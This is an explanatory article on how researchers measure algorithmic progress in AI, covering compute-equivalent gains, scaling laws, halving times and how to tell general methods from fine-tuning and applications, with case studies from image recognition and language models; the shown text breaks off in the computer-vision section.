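# Measuring Algorithmic Progress in AI: General Methods, Fine-Tuning and Applications

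## What does it mean to measure progress in AI algorithms?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. Algorithms are one of three inputs to the advance of the field, along with training computation and data. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, use this split and observe that algorithms have traditionally been harder to quantify than compute and data. Because a better algorithm has no unit of its own, as computing power and text do, researchers have to infer the size of the improvement from its effect on results.

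An essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, explains why the size of this progress matters. If methods improve quickly, a capability that only the best-funded laboratory can afford to train today will soon be within reach of many others, some of them dangerous, and more powerful systems may arrive earlier than growth in computing power alone would suggest.

The word "algorithm" is used loosely in AI. It can mean a general method, such as a new network design, that improves learning across many tasks. It can also mean fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more targeted set of examples, or an application, where researchers apply an established method to a new field such as protein structure. People who disagree about how fast algorithms improve may be counting different things.

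### Models, training and loss

A model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Nearly all leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter. During training, the developers' software feeds examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network's architecture specifies which units are connected and what operations they perform.

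Two architectures come up often in this literature, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the transformer. The LSTM was a standard choice for language before 2017. It processes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and passes a compact internal state from each step to the next, so information from early in a text must persist through many steps to affect the output. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, instead uses an "attention" mechanism that connects each token directly to other tokens and weights them by relevance. During training, it can process all positions in a text in parallel. Most state-of-the-art general-purpose models now use the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

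Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and it is a count. (The speed of a chip, in operations per second, has a confusingly similar abbreviation.) For a transformer there is a handy approximation, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

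Developers train AI models in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a language model usually learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result, for instance by fine-tuning on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones.

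The usual measure of pretraining performance is the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over all positions, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a loss of zero would mean that the model predicted every token correctly with complete certainty. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L, and is somewhat easier to picture. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Both numbers depend on the text used to measure them, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give as a reason why it is hard to compare performance between datasets. The way a developer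 splits text into tokens can also change both numbers.

Most users care less about a model's loss than about whether it can solve an equation or fix a program. Benchmarks measure abilities like these with a scoring rule and a fixed set of tasks, such as photographs to classify or mathematics problems to solve.

### Why raw scores do not add up

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure by benchmark scores, partly because gains on different benchmarks can't be converted into a common unit. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) ask how a ten per cent gain in accuracy on a mathematics benchmark compares with the same gain on a multiple-choice knowledge test, or with a ten per cent reduction in perplexity.

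Even within one test, equal gains in score need not be equal gains in ability. Hernandez and Brown contrast a rise in accuracy from 89 to 94 per cent with one from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts errors by a little under half and the second cuts them about 500-fold. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, makes a more general point with chess. Each doubling of a program's speed doubles the number of positions it can examine, while its Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) rises by roughly equal steps. The same progress is therefore exponential when measured in positions examined and linear when measured in Elo, so a claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down means little without a stated measure.

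Tests also become less useful over time, and this happens faster than it used to. According to Hernandez and Brown, machines took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and nine months on GLUE, a suite of language tasks. Record scores are also usually reported without the compute used to achieve them. A laboratory that beats the old record with a new method and ten times the compute has not shown how much the method contributed.

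Algorithmic progress is easier to measure in older parts of computer science. To sort a list of n items, a naive method takes on the order of n² steps, while quicksort takes on the order of n log n on average. For a million items, that is roughly a trillion steps against 20 million. Both methods produce the same sorted list, so they can be compared by number of steps alone. This kind of analysis is impractical for machine learning, which gives approximate answers to problems whose difficulty nobody can state precisely. Hernandez and Brown instead choose one level of performance and count the FLOP each method takes to reach it. Similarly, Ho and colleagues define a method as two times better than another if it achieves the same result with half the compute.

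One can also fix the compute and measure how much the score improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats these as two ways of thinking about the same progress. Fixing the performance has the advantage of giving a ratio of FLOP, and a factor of two in FLOP means the same thing whatever the test.

Measuring the cost of reaching a fixed capability level doesn't show whether the best attainable performance is improving. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark on which scoring 50 per cent could become cheaper every year while the best attainable score stays at 75. Measurement also can't begin until some model has reached the chosen level, so it records only catch-up progress, the fall in the cost of matching an existing capability. It leaves out frontier progress, the contribution of better methods to capabilities that no model had before, because there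 is no earlier cost to compare with. Hernandez and Brown suspect that this unmeasured part is the larger one. They guess, for example, that scaling up DQN, a game-playing method from 2013, to match the later program AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken a thousand times more compute, or even more than that, though this is a thought experiment that nobody has run.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that the cost of reaching a fixed score would be enough to measure progress if each new generation of models reached every score for the same fraction of the old cost. But METR sees some reason to think that new models instead reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any cost. Although METR is discussing the cost of running a model, the same reasoning applies to training.

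### Scaling laws and the compute-equivalent gain

To say how much compute an old method would have required, researchers need to know how performance responds to compute. For loss, the relationship is remarkably regular. In its simplest form, the scaling law is

L = E + a C^(-α)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the part that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and that no amount of compute removes. The constants a and α come from fitting the curve to a series of training runs, and α sets how quickly the remaining error shrinks.

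Ho and colleagues start from L = E + A/N^p + B/D^q, which has separate terms for model size N and amount of data D. This reduces to the simple form if the developer divides each compute budget C = 6ND optimally between model size and data. Both error terms then fall as the same power of compute, with exponent α = pq/(p + q).

The exponents are small, which is why training takes so much compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for small modern transformers and cite 0.154 from an influential earlier study that used different data and a different tokenizer. Halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 90 times the compute at an exponent of 0.154 and about 1,700 times at 0.093.

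With a curve like this in hand, any improvement can be converted into the compute that would have had the same effect. Davidson and colleagues call the result the compute-equivalent gain, and compute it in four steps:

1. Train a model without the improvement, using compute C, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the improvement, using the same C, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would take to match it.
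4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an old method reaches a loss of 2.50 with 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and a new one reaches the same loss with 1 × 10^21. The new method needs a third of the compute, so its gain is 3. If a laboratory switches methods but keeps the larger budget, its loss falls instead. With an irreducible loss of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093, both of which Gundlach and colleagues use, the reducible part falls from 0.60 to about 0.54, and the total loss from 2.50 to 2.44. Perplexity drops from 12.2 to 11.5, or six per cent. The threefold compute gain and the six per cent drop in perplexity describe the same improvement, but only the compute gain can be compared with a result from another test.

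Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the training compute. Teaching a model to use a calculator may greatly improve its arithmetic without improving its other abilities, whereas more pretraining tends to help with nearly everything. The gain also depends on which family of models is used as the reference.

Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. In the scaling law, a gain of G replaces C with G × C. The laboratory in the example, which uses 3 × 10^21 FLOP with the new method, has an effective compute of 9 × 10^21 FLOP of old-method compute. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by a 25-fold efficiency gain in image recognition to estimate a 7.5-million-fold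 rise in effective compute, which they label as more speculative than the rest of their paper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does the same calculation for recent years, multiplying the gains from better hardware, larger investment in hardware and more efficient algorithms to get growth of about ten times a year.

The multiplication is valid only if the gain is the same at every scale. A method that gives a factor of 3 in a small experiment must also give a factor of 3 in the largest training run. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the new method's curve must be the old one shifted sideways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which puts effective compute into an economic model, states explicitly that the symmetry between compute and algorithms relies on progress being "scale-free". Gundlach and colleagues drop this assumption and write the gain as a function of compute, f(C),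 because some improvements give larger gains in larger runs.

### From halving times to yearly rates

Studies often report how long it takes for the compute requirement to fall by half. If that time is h months, a year contains 12/h halvings, and the yearly factor is

2^(12/h)

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train image classifiers to a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year (2^0.75). Ho and colleagues found a halving time of about eight months for language models, or growth of about 2.8 times a year (2^1.5).

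Halving times of 16 months and eight months give similar gains over one year, but the gap grows quickly because cutting the halving time in half squares the gain over any given period. After ten years, the 16-month pace gives a gain of about 180 times and the eight-month pace about 33,000 times. Uncertainty in the halving time compounds in the same way. Ho and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence interval runs from around 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year.

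The estimated rate of algorithmic progress can depend heavily on the accuracy threshold used to measure it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated halving times for image classifiers of 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, 6.7 months at 80 per cent, and 0.67 months at 88 per cent, which was near the best performance of the time. A halving time of 0.67 months would mean a gain of roughly 250,000 times a year. Methods are unlikely to have sustained that pace, and a threshold so close to the record leaves little history over which to measure a trend. Halving times should therefore be reported with their thresholds.

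### What older computing had already shown

Researchers had earlier asked the same question about other branches of computing. Grace's 2013 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected records from six domains: logical satisfiability (SAT) solvers, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace found that gains from algorithms were generally roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and the evidence, though noisy, was consistent with hardware accounting for about half of that gain.

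Grace acknowledged that people write about algorithms that are improving and build benchmarks where improvement is easy to see, so such estimates are better read as optimistic than as typical. The SAT records support this. Solvers improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year in competitions, where the organisers set the problems before anyone knew the results. Retrospective surveys, with problems chosen afterwards, found significantly faster progress. A later survey by Sherry and Thompson, which Ho and colleagues summarise, covered more than 100 families of algorithms and found that many had stagnated and only 30 to 43 per cent had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size.

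The most striking case in this older literature is mixed-integer programming, the search for the best plan under constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. Bixby (2012) ran twelve successive versions of the commercial solver CPLEX on 1,892 real-world problems, using identical machines so that hardware played no part. Multiplying the average speed-ups from one version to the next gave a factor of more than 29,000. Releases of a newer solver, Gurobi, added another factor of 16.2. Hernandez and Brown plotted these results by release date and found that speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, yielded a factor of about 1,500 in the same period. The largest single jump, more than tenfold, came in 1998. According to Bixby, commercial codes had made almost no use of some thirty years of published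 theory until the CPLEX developers put as much of it as possible into that release.

Bixby was also chief executive of Gurobi, as Hernandez and Brown point out, and had an incentive to show large gains. They add that this was the fastest algorithmic progress they knew of in any related field over the period, so it is a poor guide to the average. However, the time limit on each run understated the gains. Runs stopped after 30,000 seconds, and a solver that had not finished got that time as its score, which made the older versions look faster than they were.

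Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, repeated the exercise for a later period, comparing the best solver available for each problem at the start and end. One of them works for a company that sells a solver. Algorithms had become about 50 times faster on mixed-integer problems and hardware about 20 times faster. The algorithmic speed-up amounts to a doubling every three and a half years, far slower than every 13 months. But the average leaves out problems the old solvers could not solve at all. Koch and colleagues note that one can produce any speed-up one likes by adding more such problems and allowing more time, so they reported separately on 149 benchmark problems that none of the old solvers could finish within 24 hours.

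## How can a general method be told apart from an application of it?

A haulier can route lorries and an airline can assign crews with the same mixed-integer solver, using different data. In these cases, it is easy to tell a faster solver from a better lorry schedule. The distinction is harder to see in a language model, because the general method, the training text and any preparation for particular tasks all affect the same weights. If a new model scores ten points higher on a law exam, the developer may have found a better architecture, which would help with nearly everything, or trained the model on a few thousand exam questions, which might help with little else.

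A general method helps across many tasks, so the natural test is to count the tasks it improves. Because that count can take years, it is tempting to rely on signs that are easier to observe: whether the technique changes the underlying model, whether others can reuse it, and whether the gain persists in larger models.

Applying these tests to four well-known techniques shows how far the tests agree. The first two, the transformer and mixture-of-experts, are architectures. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of the network consists of many parallel sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. The third, instruction tuning, is fine-tuning on examples of requests paired with good responses. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's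 answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The fourth, tool use, lets a model call other software, such as a calculator or a web browser.

### Where the tests disagree

Judged by the number of tasks it improved, the transformer would at first have looked like a translation method rather than a general one. Its inventors presented it in 2017 mainly as a translation system. Hernandez and Brown calculated that it needed 61 times less training compute than a system from three years earlier to reach the same score on a standard translation test. Its wider usefulness became clear only as others tried it on other tasks.

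Hernandez and Brown faced the same difficulty in image recognition. They attribute much of the efficiency gain there to techniques such as residual connections, which let information skip layers, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. They call these techniques relatively task-agnostic, but say the gains might be small on certain reasoning tasks and leave the question open.

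A long list of improved benchmarks doesn't prove breadth either, since a developer can prepare a model for each test in turn. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a remedy called "train-before-test", in which evaluators train every model on the task before comparing scores, so that no model benefits from having seen more of that kind of question. If a model's lead disappears after this, it probably came from familiarity with the task. But the training data is hard to choose, because on reasoning tasks different training sets can give the same base model substantially different scores. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, tests general knowledge, but its official training questions focus on reading comprehension. The paper therefore proposes a version that needs no separate training set.

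Checking whether the model changes is much easier, because its weights are either different or the same. Adopting the transformer or mixture-of-experts normally requires a new pretraining run, while a developer can give a model a calculator without changing its weights. But this check doesn't separate instruction tuning from fine-tuning a model on one company's invoices. Both change the weights, though only instruction tuning helps with many tasks.

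Economists put more weight on reuse. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies their notion of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, to AI. One mark of such a technology is that progress in it makes research in other sectors more productive. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) tries to measure how general a technology is from patent citations. One of its indicators rises as later citations of a patent spread more evenly over technology fields, and the other counts the technology classes that cite it. AI patents are less general than patents as a whole by the first indicator but more general by the second. Recent patents have also had little time to collect citations, so the method works best for old inventions.

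All four techniques pass the reuse test, since any competent developer can adopt them. Others can't readily reuse the result of applying a technique to one job. For example, instruction tuning works for many tasks, but a model that a bank has tuned to answer questions about its mortgages is an application of it. Some of the disagreement over whether fine-tuning counts as "general" probably arises because people sometimes mean the technique and sometimes the resulting model. The reuse test also gives the wrong answer when a laboratory keeps a general method secret, because nobody else can adopt it, however broad it is.

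Sorting techniques by how their benefit changes with scale gives yet another grouping. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. A calculator, by contrast, may add less once a larger model can do arithmetic reliably on its own. But a technique that keeps helping at scale isn't necessarily broad. A trick for evaluating Go positions could keep helping larger Go programs and still be useless for anything else.

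| Technique | Improves many tasks? | Changes the model? | Others can reuse it? | Gain survives at larger scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes, though this was unclear in 2017 | Yes, with new pretraining | Yes | Yes, and it grows |
| Mixture-of-experts | Yes | Yes, with new pretraining | Yes | Apparently, since developers use it in very large models |
| Instruction tuning | Yes | Yes, with a little further training | Yes, as a recipe | Probably, since large untuned models are also hard to use |
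| Tool use | Depends on the tool | Not necessarily | Yes | Depends on whether the larger model still needs the tool |

### How researchers have drawn the line

Hernandez and Brown distinguish the work that first makes a capability possible from later work that reduces the compute it needs. Their thought experiment about Go is one reason for thinking that the first part is larger. Another is AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier they use as a baseline. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had, and scaling up older methods to match it would have taken a large but unknown amount of compute. The 44-fold efficiency gain they measured from 2012 to 2019 leaves out that earlier progress. They also argue that, far enough back, many problems could only be attacked by brute-force search, which needs explosively more compute as the problem grows. In their argument, the step from there to methods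 that work at all is an astronomically larger gain than any later one. They guess that new capabilities might represent a further 100-fold gain or more.

The brute-force argument is sound, but it counts all progress since brute force, much of it made long before 2012, so it can't show how the gains of a single decade divide. The AlexNet and Go examples are more relevant, although both depend on how much compute would be needed for training runs that nobody has carried out. Hernandez and Brown suggest estimating this from scaling laws, which would work if an old method's curve holds far beyond the runs used to fit it.

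Their division between new capabilities and more efficient ways to reach existing ones also differs from the division between general methods and applications. AlphaGo was both a new capability and an application of neural networks and search to one board game. The transformer is among the field's most general methods, but it appears in their data as a reduction in the compute needed to train a translation model.

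In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, separates improvements to the base model, the network as it comes out of pretraining, from improvements in how its abilities are used. "Algorithmic efficiencies" give a better base model for the same compute, while "unhobbling" brings out abilities that the base model has but can't readily use. Mixture-of-experts counts as an efficiency, and RLHF, tools and scaffolding count as unhobbling. Aschenbrenner estimates that efficiency has grown roughly threefold a year (about half an order of magnitude). Unhobbling is hard to measure on the same scale, but Aschenbrenner judges that its gains are at least roughly as large, and that the two kinds of algorithmic progress together may account for most of the recent gains.

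The word "unhobbling" implies that the model already had the ability, which is difficult to establish. If a model solves equations only after further training, the training may have released an existing skill or taught a new one. Longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, also fit the category badly. Aschenbrenner lists them under unhobbling, but in the same passage he calls them effectively a large gain in compute efficiency, because a small model given 100,000 relevant tokens can outperform a much larger one given 4,000.

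In 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the boundary much further downstream. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan presents their framework as a path from methods to products, early adoption and the adaptation of working life. Benchmarks measure methods such as large language models. Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without a tool, measure products such as an AI code editor. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track adaptation.

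The framework treats applications as products, so it does little to separate the transformer from instruction tuning, as both are methods and belong to an earlier stage. It is useful for showing that a gain at one stage implies little about the next. A model can pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Narayanan also cites a figure that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, and an estimate that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

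The most detailed scheme comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress in language models into five categories:

- changes to the core learning algorithm, such as new architectures and optimizers (the procedures that adjust the weights);
- techniques that make long context windows practical;
- optimisations for a particular set of chips and a particular training set-up;
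- better data, including text that stronger models generate;
- changes that Byrnes doesn't think "efficiency" can really capture, among them RLHF, reasoning training, tools and the handling of images.

Mixture-of-experts is part of the core algorithm. Byrnes first estimated its value at about a factor of two, then suggested three after a reader pointed to refinements in DeepSeek-V3. That model has 256 specialised sub-networks per layer and sends each token to eight of them.

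Gains in the optimisation category can be counted twice. Suppose a laboratory's chips run at 60 per cent of their theoretical speed. The laboratory buys more chips, and communication between them lowers the figure to 40 per cent. Engineers then bring it back to 60. The laboratory could record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while an outsider would see the same utilisation as before and more compute. Multiplying the laboratory's gain by its growth in compute would count the engineers' work twice.

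Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small open model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The roughly 600-fold saving could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from better data. Byrnes chose these factors as a rough check on whether the scheme's categories could plausibly account for the total, and didn't measure them separately.

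Byrnes disclaims expertise in language models and revised the essay heavily after readers objected to parts of it. One commenter objects to the classification, arguing that a small model with RLHF or reasoning training can match a much larger base model without it, so the ratio of their training compute is an efficiency gain like any other. The same commenter counts synthetic data as algorithmic progress, because a better algorithm produces better data. Byrnes replies that the best-known estimate of the trend, by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, used perplexity, so gains that appear only in benchmarks couldn't have contributed to it.

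Both can be right, because the answer depends on which kind of performance one holds fixed. RLHF isn't meant to improve prediction of ordinary text, so a study of perplexity would show little or no gain from it. But Aschenbrenner notes that when people rated the answers, a small model with RLHF did as well as one more than 100 times larger without it.

### What a regression can separate

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, avoid sorting techniques by hand. They estimate how much of the difference between models' scores goes with compute, how much with release date and how much with the developer, and then look at what remains. Their data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The equation is

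ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, after a correction for random guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which stretches the ends of the scale: a rise from 94 to 97 per cent counts for about as much as a rise from 50 to 67. β₀ is a constant, and the other terms on the right divide up the differences between models:

- β_c log₁₀(c) is the effect of training compute c, which Mertens and colleagues calculate as 6ND.
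- δ_t is a shift common to all models from the same release period. There are three periods of roughly equal length, and the earliest is the baseline.
- ν_j is a constant advantage or disadvantage of the developer. Ten major developers each have their own, and the rest form three groups by the size of their models.
- ε is whatever the other terms don't explain about the individual model.

Ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model from 30 per cent to about 49. With this figure, any of the other effects can be turned into a compute factor. An effect δ is worth as much as multiplying compute by

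M = 10^(δ/β_c)

For the latest release period, δ is 0.692 and β_c is 0.789, so M is about 7.5. In early 2023, matching the performance of a model from late 2024 would have taken about 7.5 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues call this shared algorithmic progress.

The 7.5-fold gain was not spread evenly over time, and its estimated size depends heavily on which models are included. The coefficient for the middle period was already 0.702, so the entire gain had occurred by then. For the 122 models from major developers, the same formula gives a gain of about 2.2 times, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. For the half of those models with the most compute, it gives about 51 times.

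The most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, use compute up to 61 times more efficiently than the group of small developers that serves as the baseline. DeepSeek is only 2.3 times more efficient than that group, so the widest gap between two named developers is about 27-fold. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th.

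At the frontier, these factors matter much less than the growth in compute. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the earliest period, scored 30 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the latest period, scored 85 per cent with nearly 5,000 times the compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute roughly 80 to 90 per cent of frontier models' performance to compute, including 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5. The rise in compute alone would have been enough to produce the whole improvement. GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, date and developer would predict.

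GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, since OpenAI hasn't published it. When Mertens and colleagues removed all models with compute figures from that source, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the latest period. Compute was still the largest contributor to the gain over Llama, at 1.5 points of log-odds compared with 0.7 for shared progress. They also left out reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they included the ten reasoning models in their collection, frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale, though compute remained the largest factor.

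The compute share may also include some algorithmic progress. The equation gives a better method the same multiplier at every scale. If newer methods work especially well in large models, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM, part of that gain would look like a stronger effect of compute. Mertens and colleagues checked for this by letting the compute coefficient change over time. It rose from 0.64 to about 0.80, but the rise could have been due to chance.

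Below the frontier, by contrast, shared and developer-specific progress contributed about equally. Among major developers, the compute used to train the smallest model that could score at least 15 per cent fell 50-fold. Some of that compute may have been spent elsewhere rather than saved. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models (stronger models whose outputs help to train smaller ones) among a developer's possible advantages, but c includes only the compute used to train the smaller model itself.

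General methods and applications can both end up in any term of the regression other than compute. A general method that a laboratory keeps private raises that laboratory's ν. A trick for multiple-choice tests that every developer copies raises δ, just as a new architecture would. The regression therefore separates shared progress from private progress much better than it separates general progress from applied progress.

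The leftover term, ε, combines more kinds of difference than any other term. It accounts for 47 per cent of the variation in scores across the full sample, compared with 32 per cent for compute. Much of it may be fine-tuning. The public leaderboard that supplied most of the scores had 770 entries built on only 211 base models, and when the amount of training data for a variant was unknown, Mertens and colleagues used the figure for its base model. Two such variants from the same developer and period have identical values for every other term, so ε contains the whole difference between their scores. ε also includes specialisation in particular subjects, differences in data between one developer's models, inventions a developer made partway through the period, and errors in the compute estimates and scores.

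A second benchmark helps a little to separate general methods from specialisation. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the shared gain rose only from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, but the spread between individual models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. One could compare each model's leftover across many benchmarks. A better general method should raise it on all of them, while specialisation should raise it on only a few. However, a developer who had prepared a model for every test would still appear to have found a general method unless the evaluators first gave all the models the same practice.

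## How fast have general training methods improved?

Most studies of general training methods use a long-established task, usually labelling photographs or predicting ordinary text, to limit the effect of preparing models for particular tests. Each study therefore covers a narrow part of AI, and the case for a general rate of progress depends on whether the studies' results agree.

### Retraining image classifiers to the standard of 2012

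Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, retrained AlexNet on ImageNet and took its accuracy as the bar for everything that followed. AlexNet put the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of the photographs. They then trained popular later architectures, mostly from public code with its suggested settings, and noted when each one first matched AlexNet. The training compute up to that moment is

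operations per photograph × photographs per pass × number of passes

where a pass, or epoch, is one run through the whole training set. AlexNet took 90 passes. EfficientNet, an architecture from 2019, took four, and each of those passes needed half as many operations. Together these savings come to a factor of 44. The table splits the saving in the same way for each architecture that held the efficiency record for a time.

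| Architecture | Saving from fewer passes | Saving from fewer operations per pass | Total saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet's 0.38 means that each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations as AlexNet's, but GoogLeNet learned so much more from each pass that its training still took fewer operations in total. ShuffleNet used fewer operations per pass than GoogLeNet but needed more passes.

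Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same years. But the 44-fold figure depends on some choices that have little to do with the quality of the later architectures. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 passes, and the last 28 added only 0.3 points. If its inventors had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain and a halving time of about 18 months.

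The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, matters more. Developers lower it as training goes on. Under the usual schedule it dropped tenfold after 30 passes, and many of the newer models matched AlexNet on pass 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden drops with a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. Part of the measured gain therefore depends on how the models were retrained years later rather than on their architectures, although a better schedule is arguably a better training method and belongs in the total. The EfficientNet figure may be less affected, because its developers supplied the data on its training compute.

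Other choices made the gain look smaller. AlexNet's developers tuned their model for AlexNet-level accuracy, while the developers of later models aimed higher. The public version of AlexNet also started from better initial weights than the original, which made the baseline stronger. And counting operations leaves out the gains from lower numerical precision, which makes each operation faster. Hernandez and Brown think 44 could well be an underestimate.

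Hernandez and Brown also tested a higher accuracy target, the 92.9 per cent reached by ResNet-50, a 2015 architecture. The compute needed fell tenfold in four years, or by half every 17 months, close to the 16 months found for the lower target. Rates were faster outside image recognition. The transformer's gain in translation amounts to a halving every six months. In the board game Go, AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the compute after about a year, and OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 with a fifth of the compute after two months. Hernandez and Brown treat the Go and Dota results separately because each was largely the work of one group over a short period. The first version of a system probably has many inefficiencies to remove, so the Dota rate, a halving every 25 days, is unlikely to continue.

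Counting operations instead of dollars also avoids mistaking cheaper computing for better learning methods. In DawnBench, a public contest, entrants cut the cost of training a model to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. Most of that reduction can't have come from better learning methods if the operations needed fell only tenfold in four years. Cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and fuller use of them all contributed.

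### Fitting a curve to image recognition

The threshold method uses only the few models that set efficiency records, and its answer can change a great deal with the chosen accuracy. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted one equation to more than a hundred published ImageNet models at once. They used each model's accuracy and training compute as its inventors had originally built it, and left out later re-implementations. The equation is

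accuracy = σ(X) × σ(Z)

X = a₀ + a₁t + a₂ ln(compute)

Z = b₀ + b₁t + b₂ ln(images)

Here t is the number of years since 2012, and accuracy now counts only the model's single best guess. X is effective compute and Z is effective data. Each can rise when developers use more of the input or when methods improve over time. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since the equation multiplies two such terms, a model needs enough of both compute and data to score well.

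The ratio of two coefficients gives the rate of progress. A year of better methods adds a₁ = 0.159 to X, and raising the natural logarithm of compute by one adds a₂ = 0.154. To match a year of better methods with compute alone, a developer would have to raise the logarithm by 0.159/0.154, or about 1.03, which means multiplying compute by e^1.03, or 2.8. At that rate, effective compute doubles every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the equation to many random resamples of their data and got a mean doubling time of about nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months, or yearly gains of between 1.4 and 8 times.

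They found no clear improvement in the use of data (b₁ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero). This is consistent with the large fall in the number of passes that Hernandez and Brown measured, because data here means the number of different photographs. Making fewer passes over the same photographs counts as saving compute.

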